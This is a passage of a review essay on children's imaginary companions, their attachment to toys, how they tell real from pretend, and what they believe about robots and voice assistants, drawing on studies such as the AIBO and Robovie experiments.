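Taylor and Mottweiler add that a child can walk confidently past a frightening dog with an invisible tiger alongside. In this example, the companion comes close to being a secure base. But the example is an illustration, and these interviews record what people said about companions. That is weaker evidence than watching children explore, as Passman and Weisberg did with the blanket.

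How a child relates to an imaginary companion may matter more than having one. In Gleason and Kalpidou's *Imaginary Companions and Young Children's Coping and Competence*, neither having a companion nor its type predicted how 72 children aged three to six said they would cope with problems. But children who treated their companions as equals chose more constructive ways of coping than children who were in charge of theirs, and teachers rated them as more socially competent. As with the quarrelsome companions, the children may already have had these social skills and brought them to the relationship.

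### The lonely child and the evidence

Taylor and Mottweiler think that most children who have imaginary companions have them because they are fun, and that these children are on average less shy and more outgoing than others. The stereotype is of a shy, withdrawn child with emotional problems who needs real friends. It came partly from clinical case studies, since a psychiatrist who meets imaginary companions only in patients will naturally link them with illness. It also has some truth, because children do tell their companions about painful things that have happened at home.

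In Davis and colleagues' study, five-year-olds with imaginary companions were neither better nor worse adjusted than their classmates without them. Mothers and teachers both filled in a standard questionnaire. On the scale for emotional and peer problems, which runs from 0 to 20, children with companions averaged 4.1 and the others 3.9. On conduct problems and hyperactivity, the averages were 6.6 and 6.8. The children with companions came from slightly better-off families, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Other studies have found that children with companions are more often firstborn or only children. Preschool girls are more likely than boys to have a companion, but by seven the boys have caught up.

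Lack of company may still play a part. Yamaguchi and Moriguchi (2022), in *Did Children Interact With Their Personified Objects During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, asked 560 caregivers of children aged two to nine about companions in September 2019 and in April 2020. The odds that a child had a personified object were twice as high during the pandemic (odds ratio 2.01, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.00). Invisible friends did not become more common. If children invented companions mainly to replace missing friends, invisible friends would probably have increased too, because mothers connect them with a need for a relationship. Children stuck at home may simply have spent more time with their toys.

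Children with imaginary companions seem to have an advantage in how they use words. Their vocabulary scores in Davis and colleagues' study were nearly the same as those of children without companions (103.1 and 103.6). Davis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Roby and Kidd in which a child had to describe one of four similar pictures so that an adult behind a barrier could pick it out. The pictures might show the same clown with a red or a green collar and one of two hats. Children with companions were better at giving only the details the adult needed, but no better at choosing a picture from someone else's description. In another study, children with companions told richer stories, although their language ability was no greater.

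One explanation for all this is that a child with an invisible friend gets practice thinking about what somebody else knows. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others think and want "theory of mind". The evidence is mixed on whether children with companions have better theory of mind. Taylor and Carlson found a positive correlation among 152 preschoolers. Davis and colleagues gave the children in their study six tasks, such as predicting where a person will look for an object that was moved without their knowledge. Children with companions passed 4.2 on average and the others 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier studies may have disagreed because they used different tasks.

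Davis and colleagues found that children with imaginary companions were more likely to mention mental characteristics when describing a real friend. They asked each child to talk about a best friend and sorted the remarks into four categories. "She rides a bicycle" is about behaviour and "He has light brown hair" is about appearance. "He's kind when I hurt myself" counts as mental because it refers to how the friend responds to the child's feelings, but calling a friend "nice" without explaining why did not count. The coder did not know which children had companions. Among those who did, 29.6% of remarks were mental, against 12.6% for the others. Having a companion accounted for about 14% of the variation between children after the researchers had allowed for vocabulary, sex and family background, which is a large effect in this field. However, the children made only about five remarks each,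 so the difference is roughly one extra remark about a friend's mind.

The two results are consistent if children with imaginary companions are no better at working out what others think but are more likely to do so without being asked. Davis and colleagues call this a gap between competence and performance.

### Which comes first

These comparisons between children with and without companions are correlational. Playing with a companion may make a child more attentive to minds, a child already interested in minds may be more likely to invent a companion, or something in the family could lead to both. Children's own interests seem to explain at least part of the difference. In the 1993 study, 12 children with companions scored 14.2 out of 15 for involvement in the telephone game, while 15 children without companions, who had to pretend that a real friend was visiting, scored 11.0. Taylor and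 colleagues then asked five more children with companions to telephone a real friend, and these children scored 14.0. So the difference lay more in the children than in whom they were calling, although this last group was small.

Moriguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Attribution toward Non-Human Objects during Infancy Predicts Imaginary Companion Status*, reported that whether infants saw goals in the behaviour of non-human things predicted whether they had an imaginary companion at preschool age. This supports the idea that some children are inclined from early on to see minds around them. The evidence is thin because the study had only 19 children, and all but four had a companion, nearly always a toy.

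The same doubt applies to a more recent finding about autistic children. Davis, Slater and colleagues (*Autistic children who create imaginary companions*, 2022) found that almost half of parents of autistic children aged 5 to 12 reported that their child had an imaginary companion. These children had stronger social skills and understood other minds better than autistic children without one, and language ability did not explain the difference. But the parents reported on both the companions and the children's abilities, and a parent who sees a child as imaginative and sociable may be more likely to report a companion.

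An experiment could establish the direction of causation by asking some children to create a companion and later comparing them with children who had not. Davis, King and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers must first find out whether children can create companions on request that resemble those they invent spontaneously.

The best evidence on what happens later comes from Taylor, Hulette and Dishion (2010), in *Longitudinal outcomes of young high risk adolescents*. They interviewed 152 American middle school pupils at high risk of developing problem behaviours. Thirteen still had an imaginary companion, 31 used to have one and 108 had never had one. The old stereotype fits better at this age, since classmates tended not to name those 13 as people they liked, and their parents reported more problem behaviour than other parents did. The 13 also used more positive coping strategies.

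By the end of high school, however, the pupils who had a companion in middle school scored better than the rest on a combined measure of adjustment. The study by Taylor, Hulette and Dishion was observational, so it does not show that companions helped. Pupils who cope well may keep companions longer and also do better later. Only 13 pupils had companions, so different outcomes for a few of them could have changed the result. The study does give parents and teachers a reason not to treat a twelve-year-old's invisible friend as a bad sign in itself.

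## Whether children know what is real

One child in Taylor and colleagues' 1993 study insisted that the television stay on when the house was empty, so that an imaginary companion would not be lonely or bored. At bathtime, one mother dried the companion as well as her own child. Adults who hear such stories may conclude that the child thinks somebody is there. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

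1. The child feels real love for the thing, or real fear of it.
2. People can feel such love or fear only for what they believe to be real.
3. So the child believes that the thing is real.

"Real" has more than one meaning. Bunce (2007), in *Children's understanding of distinctions between 'real' and 'not-real'*, separates two. "Are witches real?" is about whether witches exist, while "Is this real leather?" is about whether the leather is genuine. Toys raise a further question, because a teddy bear plainly exists but adults wonder whether the child thinks it has feelings. With an invisible friend, they wonder whether the child thinks anyone is there. A child could be right about one of these and wrong about the other.

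Few people would doubt that children's feelings are real. Some children in the copying-machine experiment would not part with a bedtime object even for a moment. Fear of imagined things can be just as strong. In *Interview with Alison Bourchier* (Smyth, 2001), Bourchier, a psychologist who studies pretence, says she was "completely terrified" of the monsters she imagined under her bed. The argument is about what children believe and whether their feelings depend on those beliefs.

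### Piaget's confused child

Piaget thought that children's animism came from a failure to separate their own minds from the world. He called this failure "realism" and thought it also made them confuse thoughts with things. On this view, a child who imagines a monster does not clearly understand that the monster is only a thought, and a child who has felt lonely may assume that pebbles feel lonely too. Piaget described a girl who never brought home a single flower or pebble but always several, so that they would have company.

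In 1986 the American psychologists Wellman and Estes tested whether children confuse thoughts with things. They told children aged three to five about pairs of characters, such as a boy who had a cookie and a boy who was only thinking about one. They asked whether a person could see each cookie and whether the boy could eat it the next day. According to Bunce, most of the children consistently answered correctly. They also sorted things into "real" and "not-real" with 88% accuracy. They knew that a flying dog is not real but that people can dream about one.

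Those figures may overstate how well the average child does. Taylor and colleagues asked similar cookie questions of 26 children, most of them nearly five, who got 64% right, compared with 86% for Wellman and Estes's four-year-olds. Taylor and colleagues suspected that recruitment explained the difference, since the earlier children attended a university preschool. Still, 64% is well above the 33% expected from guessing.

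Children can keep track of pretence before they can answer such questions. Harris and Kavanaugh (1993) made a naughty teddy pour make-believe tea over a toy pig, then handed two-year-olds a towel and asked them to dry the pig, which they did. Lane (2016) points out in *Children's imagination and belief* that two-year-olds also imagine pretend tea falling downwards and wetting whatever it lands on, so they bring what they know about the world into the game. Harris (2022) argues more generally in *Children's Imagination* that children's imagination draws much of its material from reality.

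Piaget's claim about animism has not held up well either. Severson and Woodard (2018), in *Imagining Others' Minds*, review decades of experiments in which children as young as three distinguished animate from inanimate things by their movement, biology and psychology. The girl with the pebbles probably did not think they were alive.

She may still have thought they could be lonely. Severson and Woodard cite several studies in which children attributed thoughts or feelings to a machine while saying it was not alive. Some researchers have suggested that children talk like this only when the questions put them in "play mode". Severson and Woodard disagree, because in other studies children seemed to mean what they said.

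### The monster in the box

In 1991 Paul Harris and his colleagues tested whether children could still tell real things from imaginary ones when frightened. They first asked four- and six-year-olds whether ordinary cups, imaginary cups and imaginary creatures, such as a flying witch, were real and whether other people could see them. Between 86% and 90% of the answers were correct.

Each child pretended that one box contained a puppy and another a monster that liked to bite fingers. The experimenters asked the children which box they would put a finger into, and whether they would rather use a stick. Most of the children insisted the monster was pretend, but they still avoided its box, and those who did go near it preferred the stick.

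In another experiment, the adult left the room while a hidden camera filmed the child. Some children later admitted they had wondered whether the creature might be in the box after all. Harris and his colleagues concluded that children reliably distinguish real from imaginary things, but that imagining something tempts them to think it might exist.

Psychologists disagree about whether young children know that imagining a thing cannot make it real. The best evidence that they may not comes from Woolley and Wellman (1993), who asked children to imagine that an object such as a pencil was in an empty box. About half of the three-year-olds said that they would find a real one inside. A pencil is not frightening, so fear cannot explain their answers.

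This explanation works less well for older children. Johnson and Harris (1994) had four- and six-year-olds check that two boxes were empty and then imagine a fairy or an ice-cream cone inside one of them. 84% said they were just pretending. When the experimenter left for two minutes, some children looked in the boxes. Those who did were more likely to admit they had wondered whether the thing was there, and to mention magic. Hardly any said their own imagining could have put it there.

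Johnson and Harris preferred the simpler explanation that people judge an event as more likely when an example comes easily to mind, as when a recent plane crash makes flying seem more dangerous. A child who has just imagined a fairy in a box has such an example in mind, and some children dismiss the thought more readily than others. Bourchier and Davis tested this in 2000 by having children put pictures of animals into boxes instead of pretending that animals were there. The children treated the boxes in much the same way as when they pretended.

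That result also counts against the idea that the children were only playing along. Golomb and Galasso (1995) proposed this after repeating the monster experiment, this time giving the children toys to play with and clearly ending the game. The children who still opened the boxes talked as if they were carrying on the pretence. However, Golomb and Galasso made both changes at once, and their experimenter stayed in the room. An adult's presence can matter a great deal. Subbotsky (1994) told children aged four to six about a box that turned pictures into objects when someone recited magic words. Most said this could not really happen, but once they were alone with a similar box, 90% tried the words.

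Subbotsky took this to mean that children hold two sets of beliefs, a sensible one for talking to adults and a magical one that guides what they do. But people lose nothing by trying a magic word, so they may try one even if they think it almost certainly won't work. Opening a box is weak evidence of magical belief for the same reason. In Bourchier and Davis's study, most children opened the boxes before anyone had said what might be in them, and six- and seven-year-olds opened them more often than four- and five-year-olds. The older children were surely not more gullible, and Bourchier and Davis suggest that they suspected a trick.

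The children may instead have felt afraid without believing there was anything to fear. In 1986 the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues filled two bottles with tap water in front of adults and had the adults label one "sugar" and the other "cyanide". The adults preferred to drink from the bottle marked "sugar", although they knew both contained tap water. A child who picks up the stick may be doing the same thing. This would not explain the three-year-olds who expected to find a pencil.

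Woolley and Phelps (1994) tested children in a situation where a mistake would have practical consequences. They used four boxes. The first held a real sock, the child imagined a sock in the second, the third was empty and the fourth stayed shut. Another adult then came in and said they needed a sock. Almost all the children handed over the box with the real sock, although three-year-olds were more likely than older children to say that the box with the imagined sock really had one in it.

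No single explanation covers all of these results. Many three-year-olds seem unsure whether imagining a thing can make it appear. By four or five, most children know it can't, but a vivid idea or a fright can still make them hesitate, especially when an adult has set up a strange situation and left the room. Harris later cited the 1991 study, in a passage reproduced in Playvolution HQ's *Trusting What You're Told*, as evidence that preschoolers know an imagined witch is not real.

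### What children say about their invisible friends

An imaginary companion is a better test than a monster in a laboratory. The child has invented it, usually likes it, and may have had it for months. The child also imagines it in the room, one of the conditions under which Harris and his colleagues thought children might confuse the imaginary with the real.

Taylor and Mottweiler looked for signs of confusion in the transcripts of interviews with 86 children who had invisible friends. They found none for 83 of the children (97%). One girl seemed to think that her companion was real, and two other children gave muddled accounts. One of the two said that the friend sometimes "turns real" and that everybody can hear him then.

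In about 40% of Taylor and Mottweiler's interviews, children said, without being asked, that their friend was pretend. When the interviewer asked how he had met his friend, one five-year-old boy said, "I just made him up in my head." A four-year-old girl said, "Her is a fake animal." Another had found the way to a place called Sillyland, which she later described as the home of all her pretend friends.

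The 97% figure is a little less reliable than it looks, because it counts children who showed no confusion, and many of them may never have raised the subject. The interviewer also calls such friends make-believe before asking about them, so a child who says yes has already accepted the label. A child who believed the friend was real might say no and be left out of the sample. Taylor and colleagues identified one such child, the one with Bla-Bla, only because a parent had mentioned the name. But a large group of believers could hardly have been missed, since so many children brought up the pretence themselves.

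A child's talk can also suggest a belief that the child does not have. Taylor and colleagues asked children with imaginary companions whether they could see and touch the companion, and whether the experimenter could. Many said yes. They asked the same questions of 13 children who had no companion and were pretending that a real friend was in the room, and 10 of them said that they or the experimenter could see or touch the friend. Several of these children had needed a lot of coaxing to pretend at all, so they were clearly not confused. Four children with companions said yes to at least one question but also told the experimenter that the companion was only pretend.

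The children probably took the questions as part of the game, because the experimenter had been acting as if she could see the friend too. Taylor and colleagues recommend that in future a second adult who has not joined the game ask the questions. They also found that children with and without imaginary companions were equally good at saying which pictured events could happen in real life.

Even the word "real" can mislead, because, as Bunce found, children use it for both existence and authenticity. A child who calls Father Christmas real may mean that he is the proper one, not a man in a costume. Bunce then tested children without using the word, by having them choose suitable characters for particular roles, such as a part in a scene with a real fire. They understood that fantasy characters are fictional better than their answers about "real" and "not-real" had suggested.

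Forcing a child to choose between "real" and "pretend" also hides doubt. Sharon and Woolley (2004), in *Do monsters dream?*, added a tray for things the child was unsure about. Preschoolers used it for 21% of their answers and sorted correctly only a third of the time. But when asked whether each character slept, had parents or could travel the whole world in one night, four- and five-year-olds gave more human qualities to the characters they had classed as real than to those classed as pretend. Children who spent more time in fantasy sorted the characters more accurately at every age.

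Children may also overstate their beliefs on purpose. *The child's pantheon* (2020) raises the possibility that some children who have stopped believing in figures like Santa Claus tell their parents that they still do.

### Minds in toys

These studies mostly concern things that do not exist, but a loved toy does exist, so the question is whether the child thinks it has a mind. In *Children attribute mental lives to toys only when they are emotionally attached*, Gjersoe, Hall and Hood found that three- and four-year-olds attributed mental states mainly to toys they were attached to. Most toys of this kind have faces, so a face alone was evidently not enough to make children think a toy had a mind.

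The children who loved a toy were also the ones who thought it had a mind. This is consistent with the argument that feeling needs belief, but the attachment may come first. Many children adopt a blanket or soft toy before their first birthday, when they are unlikely to have formed any view of its mind. The attachment may later lead the child to see a mind in the toy, which would fit the finding, described earlier, that lonely people are more inclined to attribute human traits to an alarm clock. Children may also pretend more with the toys they love and carry the pretence into their answers.

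Severson and Woodard looked at how children's habits of pretending relate to what they say about minds. They studied 90 children, 30 each at the ages of five, seven and nine. Each child answered 12 questions, such as whether an insect thinks for itself, on a scale from 0 (no) to 3 (yes, a lot). A selection of the average scores shows that children did not see minds everywhere:

| Question | Age 5 | Age 7 | Age 9 |
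|---|---|---|---|
| Does a cheetah have feelings? | 2.13 | 1.93 | 2.27 |
| Does an insect think for itself? | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.90 |
| Does the wind do things on purpose? | 1.23 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Does a TV have feelings? | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Does a mountain have feelings? | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Animals averaged 1.53 across all the questions, and nature and technology averaged 0.59. Scores for animals rose with age, so anthropomorphism is not simply a mistake that children outgrow.

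The same children said whether they had ever pretended to be an animal, another person or a machine, and whether they had ever had an imaginary companion. Children who had pretended to be more kinds of thing attributed somewhat more to non-human things overall, even after the researchers adjusted for age (standardised coefficient 0.28). Children with invisible friends attributed more to nature and technology than children whose companions were toys, but not significantly more than children who had only pretended to be something else.

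Severson and Woodard suggest that both habits may come from one mental process, in which a child imagines having a certain thought or feeling and then projects it onto a character, a toy or the wind. An invisible friend has no body to suggest a personality, so it takes more imagining than a toy and may give more practice. The data fit this account, but the study compared children at a single time, so it cannot show which habit came first, and only 19 of the children had an invisible friend.

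Severson and Woodard also distinguish between weak and strong anthropomorphism. An adult who accuses a computer of always updating at the worst moment, without believing that it has intentions, shows the weak form. In the strong form, people would stand by the claim if asked. Severson and Woodard think their questionnaire measured the strong form because it asked children directly, but they admit that they did not test this interpretation. It is shaky, given how readily children treated Taylor's questions as part of a game.

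### Crying at films

Adults cry at films about people they know never lived. This could not happen if people had to believe someone was real to feel for them. Philosophers call this problem the paradox of fiction, and they have tried to solve it by rejecting one or another of its premises.

The American philosopher Kendall Walton rejected the claim that the feeling is real fear. In *Fearing Fictions* (1978) he described Charles, who watches a horror film in which a green slime oozes towards the camera. Charles's heart pounds and he grips his chair, but he doesn't run out of the cinema or warn anyone. Walton argued that Charles is not literally afraid of the slime but has "quasi-fear", the bodily sensations of fear, as part of a game of make-believe in which the film is a prop. He compared Charles to a child who runs away screaming from a father pretending to be a monster, then comes back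 for more.

Tamar Gendler, another American philosopher, rejected the claim that fear needs a belief. In 2008 she introduced the term "alief" for an automatic, habitual reaction that can contradict what the person believes. People on a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon may tremble because they "alieve" that they are about to fall, although they believe that they are safe. Gendler explained Rozin's bottles in the same way. Those adults had no doubt that the water was harmless, but a "cyanide" label still made them reluctant to drink it.

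*Consuming Fictions Part II* (2020) stays closer to the everyday view. A fan delighted by a baseball team's home run must both believe that the team has scored and want it to win. Some emotions, such as fright when the wind slams a door, don't require this combination. But the chapter argues that people's absorption in a story works through a similar pairing of a thought with a desire.

Walton's account fits a child who shrieks at a pretend monster and asks for another turn. It is harder to apply to Bourchier, who as a child was alone in the dark and not enjoying a game. Gendler's account explains her fear well, and also explains the child who reaches for the stick. Neither account does much to explain the four-year-olds who told Johnson and Harris that they had wondered whether the fairy was there, because wondering is a mild form of doubt and involves belief.

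Fear of a monster also differs from love of a bear because the bear, unlike the monster, exists and has a smell, a texture and a history with the child. So even if people could love only what they believe to be real, a child could love the bear without thinking that it feels anything, just as an adult can treasure a dead parent's watch. The argument at the start of this section conflates the bear being real with the bear having feelings. An invisible friend has no body for the child to love, so the film is a better comparison in that case, except that the child also makes up the story.

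Strong feelings can even make children less likely to believe that something is real. Bunce reports an experiment by Samuels and Taylor (1994) in which children said which events could really happen. They were more likely to call a realistic event fantasy when it was upsetting. If children took strong feelings as a sign that something is real, they should instead have called upsetting fantasy events real.

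### What the knowledge protects against

Knowing that something is pretend mainly protects a child from practical mistakes. The children in the sock experiment did not offer an imaginary sock to an adult who needed a real one, and a child who feeds a bear make-believe cereal does not expect the bowl to be empty afterwards. This protection is weakest at three and much stronger by five.

Knowing that something is pretend does little to stop the feelings it causes. Children who said the monster was pretend still kept their fingers away from it, and adults were also wary of a bottle of water that they had labelled "cyanide" themselves. These findings give no reason to expect that a child who agrees that a bear is only a toy will miss it less. A parent who says "It isn't real" is usually telling the child something the child already knows.

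Knowing that an invisible friend is pretend does not protect children from being misled by other people. Children know this partly because they made the friend up themselves, but most four-year-olds have no way of knowing when their parents have made up a character. Parents in the 1993 study rated 26 of the 27 children as believing that Santa Claus was very real, and about half as believing strongly in at least one character from a cartoon or film.

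Woolley and her colleagues showed in 2004 how easily adults can make children believe in an invented character. A week before Halloween they told three- and four-year-olds about the Candy Witch, a kindly figure they had just made up, who swaps children's sweets for a toy during the night. Some parents then staged a visit. After Halloween 66% of the children said that she was real, whether or not she had "visited" them, and only 25% said that she was pretend. About as many believed in Santa Claus. When a character in a story or a live scene claimed that a ghost had jumped out of a book and broken a glass, all the three-year-olds and 55% of the four-year-olds accepted the claim (Lee and colleagues, 2002).

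When children judge what is real, they pay attention to how other people talk rather than simply believing everything. In a 2006 study by Harris and his colleagues, six-year-olds were more confident that germs exist than that beings such as God do, although they had seen neither. The researchers' explanation is that adults take germs for granted ("Don't touch that, it's got germs on it") but say that they "believe in" God, which hints that others do not. Similarly, four- and five-year-olds were more likely to think that an unfamiliar creature called a "surnit" was real if they heard that scientists try to catch it than if they heard that dragons do. Children can also be too sceptical. *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* describes young children as "naïve skeptics", who tend to reject facts they meet in stories.

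A toy that calls itself the child's friend, in a voice the child did not invent, is more like the Candy Witch than like a teddy bear, because the child has to judge it by what it does and what adults say about it.

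## What children take robots and voice assistants to be

An ordinary doll has only the moods a child gives it, and it can lie in a drawer for a month without harm. In the late 1990s toy makers began to sell toys that demanded attention. The Tamagotchi, a Japanese electronic pet the size of an egg, beeped when it needed food or cleaning and died if its owner ignored it for too long. Furby, a furry talking creature from 1998, first spoke a made-up language and gradually switched to English, so its owners could feel that they had taught it.

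Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called such machines "relational artifacts". They appear to have states of mind, and people get more out of them by paying attention to those states. Turkle compared a traditional doll to an inkblot, onto which children project whatever is on their minds. A Tamagotchi gets children to look after it, and she thought people become attached to what they nurture, though not necessarily in Ainsworth's strict sense.

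A child can also be wrong about the mood of such a machine, whereas an ordinary doll has whatever mood the child gives it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described a robotic baby called Bit that stayed "upset" until someone soothed it and "hungry" until someone fed it. Bouncing it on a knee made it giggle if it was happy and cry harder if it was upset.

Most research on what children make of these machines predates large language models. The robots followed programmed routines or had a hidden human operator, and the voice assistants could do little more than answer simple requests. The percentages are therefore dated, and children might answer differently about a machine that talks well. Newer studies still find that children credit machines with thinking more readily than with hunger or pain, and that they credit them with less as they get older. But the newer work also suggests that a voice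 without a body can be enough for children to attribute a mind to a machine, and that children may want people to treat machines well for reasons unrelated to whether the machines have feelings.

### A robot dog and a stuffed dog

AIBO was a robot dog that Sony sold for about $1,500. It could walk, look for a ball and kick it, and it changed its behaviour according to how people treated it. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, in *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children* (2004), gave 80 children between nearly three and just over six years old some time with AIBO and some time with a stuffed dog of about the same size. The children answered questions while they played, and they described the two dogs in almost the same way:

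| What the questions were about | AIBO | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Being alive | 25% | 20% |
| Biology, such as eating a dog biscuit | 46% | 48% |
| Mental states, such as feeling happy | 66% | 64% |
| Friendship and comfort | 76% | 82% |
| Moral standing, such as whether hitting it is OK | 63% | 67% |

The researchers also counted what the children did on video. The two dogs got about the same amount of affection, but the children's other behaviour differed a great deal:

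| Behaviour | AIBO | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Affection, such as petting or hugging | 294 | 310 |
| Exploring, such as moving its legs | 221 | 150 |
| Startling or backing away | 143 | 1 |
| Rough treatment, such as throwing | 39 | 184 |
| Making it move or speak | 20 | 207 |
| Trying to get it to respond | 683 | 180 |

A child who wanted a stuffed dog to fetch a toy picked the dog up and hopped it along. When the robot dog AIBO was searching for its ball, a child put the ball in front of it and said, "Kick it!" In the University of Washington's *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons?* (2002), Batya Friedman, one of the researchers, says that children tend to have a rich fantasy life with a stuffed animal, whereas AIBO's cues prompt real social rapport and might blur the line between real and imaginary.

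Some of the differences have simpler explanations. Most people jump when a still object moves, whatever they believe about it, and a soft toy is more inviting to throw than a hard robot. But neither explains why children tried so often to get AIBO to respond. The interview answers are harder to interpret, because if 64% of children credit a stuffed dog with a mind, a figure of 66% for a robot doesn't show that they see anything special in robots.

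In 2009 Melson and colleagues compared the robot dog AIBO with a living dog. According to an article in *The Psychologist*, nearly half of the 72 children, aged 7 to 15, petted the robot gently at least once. Hitting AIBO seemed no more acceptable to them than hitting the living dog. *Behaving as or behaving as if?* (Severson and Carlson, 2010) reports that 21% of the children called AIBO alive, but 74% said it could have feelings and 90% said it would be wrong to destroy it. Kahn and his colleagues later noted a weakness in the question about destroying AIBO, since people might also object to destroying an expensive computer.

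### Robovie and the closet

The idea for the best-known study in this field came from a science-fiction film. According to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, a scene with a robot and a closet made members of Kahn's laboratory wonder whether a robot was more like a broom or a person. In 2007 they introduced 90 children in Seattle to a robot called Robovie.

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes 15-minute meetings between children aged 9, 12 or 15 and Robovie, a wheeled robot with a head and two arms. Robovie shook hands, talked about coral, asked for help moving a ball and played a guessing game. It also complimented the child's shoes but got their colour wrong. When it asked for a hug, 94% of the children gave it one.

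An adult then interrupted the game during Robovie's turn and told it to go into the closet. Robovie said this was unfair. When the adult answered that it was just a robot, Robovie said this hurt its feelings. At the closet door it said, "I'm scared of being in the closet." A hidden operator controlled the robot throughout, because no robot at the time could hold such a conversation on its own. When an interviewer suggested at the end that someone at a computer might have been controlling Robovie, 81% of the children rejected the idea.

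In the 50-minute interview that followed, most of the children credited Robovie with a mind, but the 15-year-olds were more sceptical:

| The child said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie could be a friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| He or she might go to Robovie for comfort when sad | 53% | 60% | 52% |
| Putting Robovie in the closet was not all right | 57% | 70% | 37% |
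| People should not be able to sell Robovie | 17% | 12% | 3% |
| Robovie should be allowed to vote | 53% | 27% | 20% |

More 15-year-olds said they might go to Robovie for comfort than said it had feelings. The question about comfort was hypothetical, and only 30 teenagers answered it, but their answers fit the evidence from blankets that an object can comfort people who don't think it feels anything.

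Almost all of the children (98%) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, 54% said it would be wrong to put Robovie there, and all of them said it would be fine to put a broom there. Kahn and colleagues then counted an objection as moral only if the child gave a reason such as fairness or harm and thought the objection would hold in a country with different customs. On this stricter test, 31% of the children morally objected to putting Robovie in the closet, and 74% to putting a person there.

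The children also treated Robovie politely. More than half did not correct its mistake about their shoes, and 37% of those who kept quiet said they had wanted to be polite or had found the situation awkward. One child did not want to embarrass someone they had just met.

The script may have raised some of these figures, since the children's answers may partly reflect trust in what they heard. Robovie told them that it had feelings and was scared, and an adult chatted with it and conceded an argument about coral. The study tested a robot that pleads for itself, and one that never mentioned feelings might have produced lower figures.

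### Voices without bodies

In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) asked whether children treat household machines the same way. They showed 127 American children aged 4 to 11 short videos of three machines: Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner; Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in a cylindrical speaker; and Nao, a small humanoid robot. The children rated each machine on a scale from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot).

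The answers fell into three groups, which the researchers labelled experience, mind and moral treatment. On experience, which included pain, hunger and fear, Nao averaged 0.83 and Roomba 0.35, and Alexa did not differ reliably from Roomba. On mind, which included thinking and knowing good from bad, Alexa scored 1.06, close to Nao's 1.19 and well above Roomba's 0.66. In Duke University's *Kids Judge Alexa Smarter Than Roomba, Say Both Deserve Kindness*, Flanagan attributes Alexa's mind score to its ability to talk.

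These scores were low, and they fell with age. The mind score dropped by 0.16 per year and the moral score by 0.14, or about one point each between the ages of 4 and 11. Older children also understood better that a program limits what a machine can do. When asked about a robot that hurt someone's toe while moving around, 82% of all the children said that Nao could have chosen not to, and 74% said the same of Roomba. By the age of ten, children no longer clearly favoured that answer.

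Xu and Warschauer (2020) asked children aged three to six to describe a Google Assistant they had just talked to. Only 17% called it a person or a girl, and all those who thought it was a living being were three years old. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues (2021) found that children aged six to ten attributed some mental and social qualities to a familiar voice assistant. Younger children attributed more of these qualities and gave it greater moral standing. In the University of Edinburgh's *Children may overestimate smart speakers’ abilities*, about three in ten of 166 children aged 6 to 11 believed a smart speaker could think for itself, and four in ten were unsure.

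Children also seem to learn what a voice assistant is good for. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) let children aged four to five and seven to eight choose between a voice assistant and a person as a source of information. The children tended to prefer the assistant for facts and the person for personal information, and this pattern was stronger among the older children. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) had a person, a robot or a voice assistant teach new words to 180 Chinese preschoolers aged about four. The children stopped trusting machines that had made mistakes but kept trusting people who had.

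### Why children object to hitting a vacuum cleaner

In Flanagan and colleagues' study, scores for moral treatment were much higher than the other scores and hardly differed between machines (1.84 for Roomba, 1.95 for Alexa and 1.92 for Nao). Children who thought a vacuum cleaner had almost no capacity for pain still said people should not hit it or yell at it. One ten-year-old said yelling might break the microphone sensors, and another said the robot would feel really sad.

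Those two answers rest on different ideas, but a yes-or-no question cannot distinguish them. Oh, Zhang and Xu (2025) therefore asked children why it would be wrong to leave Alexa out in the cold. The children mentioned damage and wasted money more often than Alexa's suffering.

Concern for property cannot explain everything that children said about Robovie. Kahn and colleagues asked them to imagine that aliens had arrived on an Earth with no people, only robots. Although no owner would lose money, 79% said it would be wrong for the aliens to crush Robovie in a machine like a car crusher. These children had just heard Robovie plead, while those in Flanagan and colleagues' study had seen a vacuum cleaner for less than twenty seconds. Concern for property and concern for the robot probably both play a part, in proportions that depend on the machine.

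### Are the children pretending?

In their title, Severson and Carlson ask whether children are behaving *as* or behaving *as if*. Children who treat a robot as a thinking, feeling being may believe that it is one, or they may only be pretending, as they do when they feed a toy bear.

The first reason to think children are pretending with robots is that they pretend so much in general. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued in 2008 that adults pretend too, and respond to a robot as they do to a character in a play. The AIBO interviews also support this view, since the children said the same things about a stuffed dog, and children often pretend with stuffed dogs.

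Severson and Carlson argue instead that pretence depends on creative control, which a child has over an invented friend but not over a robot with a built-in personality. They predict that children who build or operate a robot themselves will pretend with it as they do with other toys.

Barker, Severson and Lindner (2018), in *Children's Understanding of Robots*, found less pretend play with a robot than with a puppet. They gave 90 children aged five, seven and nine a robot dinosaur called Pleo and a stuffed animal puppet. The children spent 39% of their time with the puppet making it act or speak, but only 7% of their time with Pleo. The difference in pretend play may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Pleo moves by itself, and a child could pretend it was a real dinosaur while watching it walk.

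For her 2010 dissertation, Severson interviewed children aged seven and ten. When children said, for example, that the robot dinosaur Pleo could feel, she asked whether they had to pretend that it could. Children admitted to pretending about a stuffed animal but not about Pleo. But Pleo reacts to touch, so a child who says it can feel might mean only that it detects touch.

In *Make-Believe and Machine Minds*, Sweezy (2025) asked 45 children aged three to five about the mind of a child, a robot or a doll, then asked again while offering a prize for true beliefs. If the children had been pretending, they should have credited the robot with less of a mind the second time. Overall their answers did not change, and children who understood that other people can hold false beliefs credited all three with more, even the doll. Some children may have taken the repeated question as a hint that the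 adult wanted a different answer. With only about 15 children per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

### Are they mistaken?

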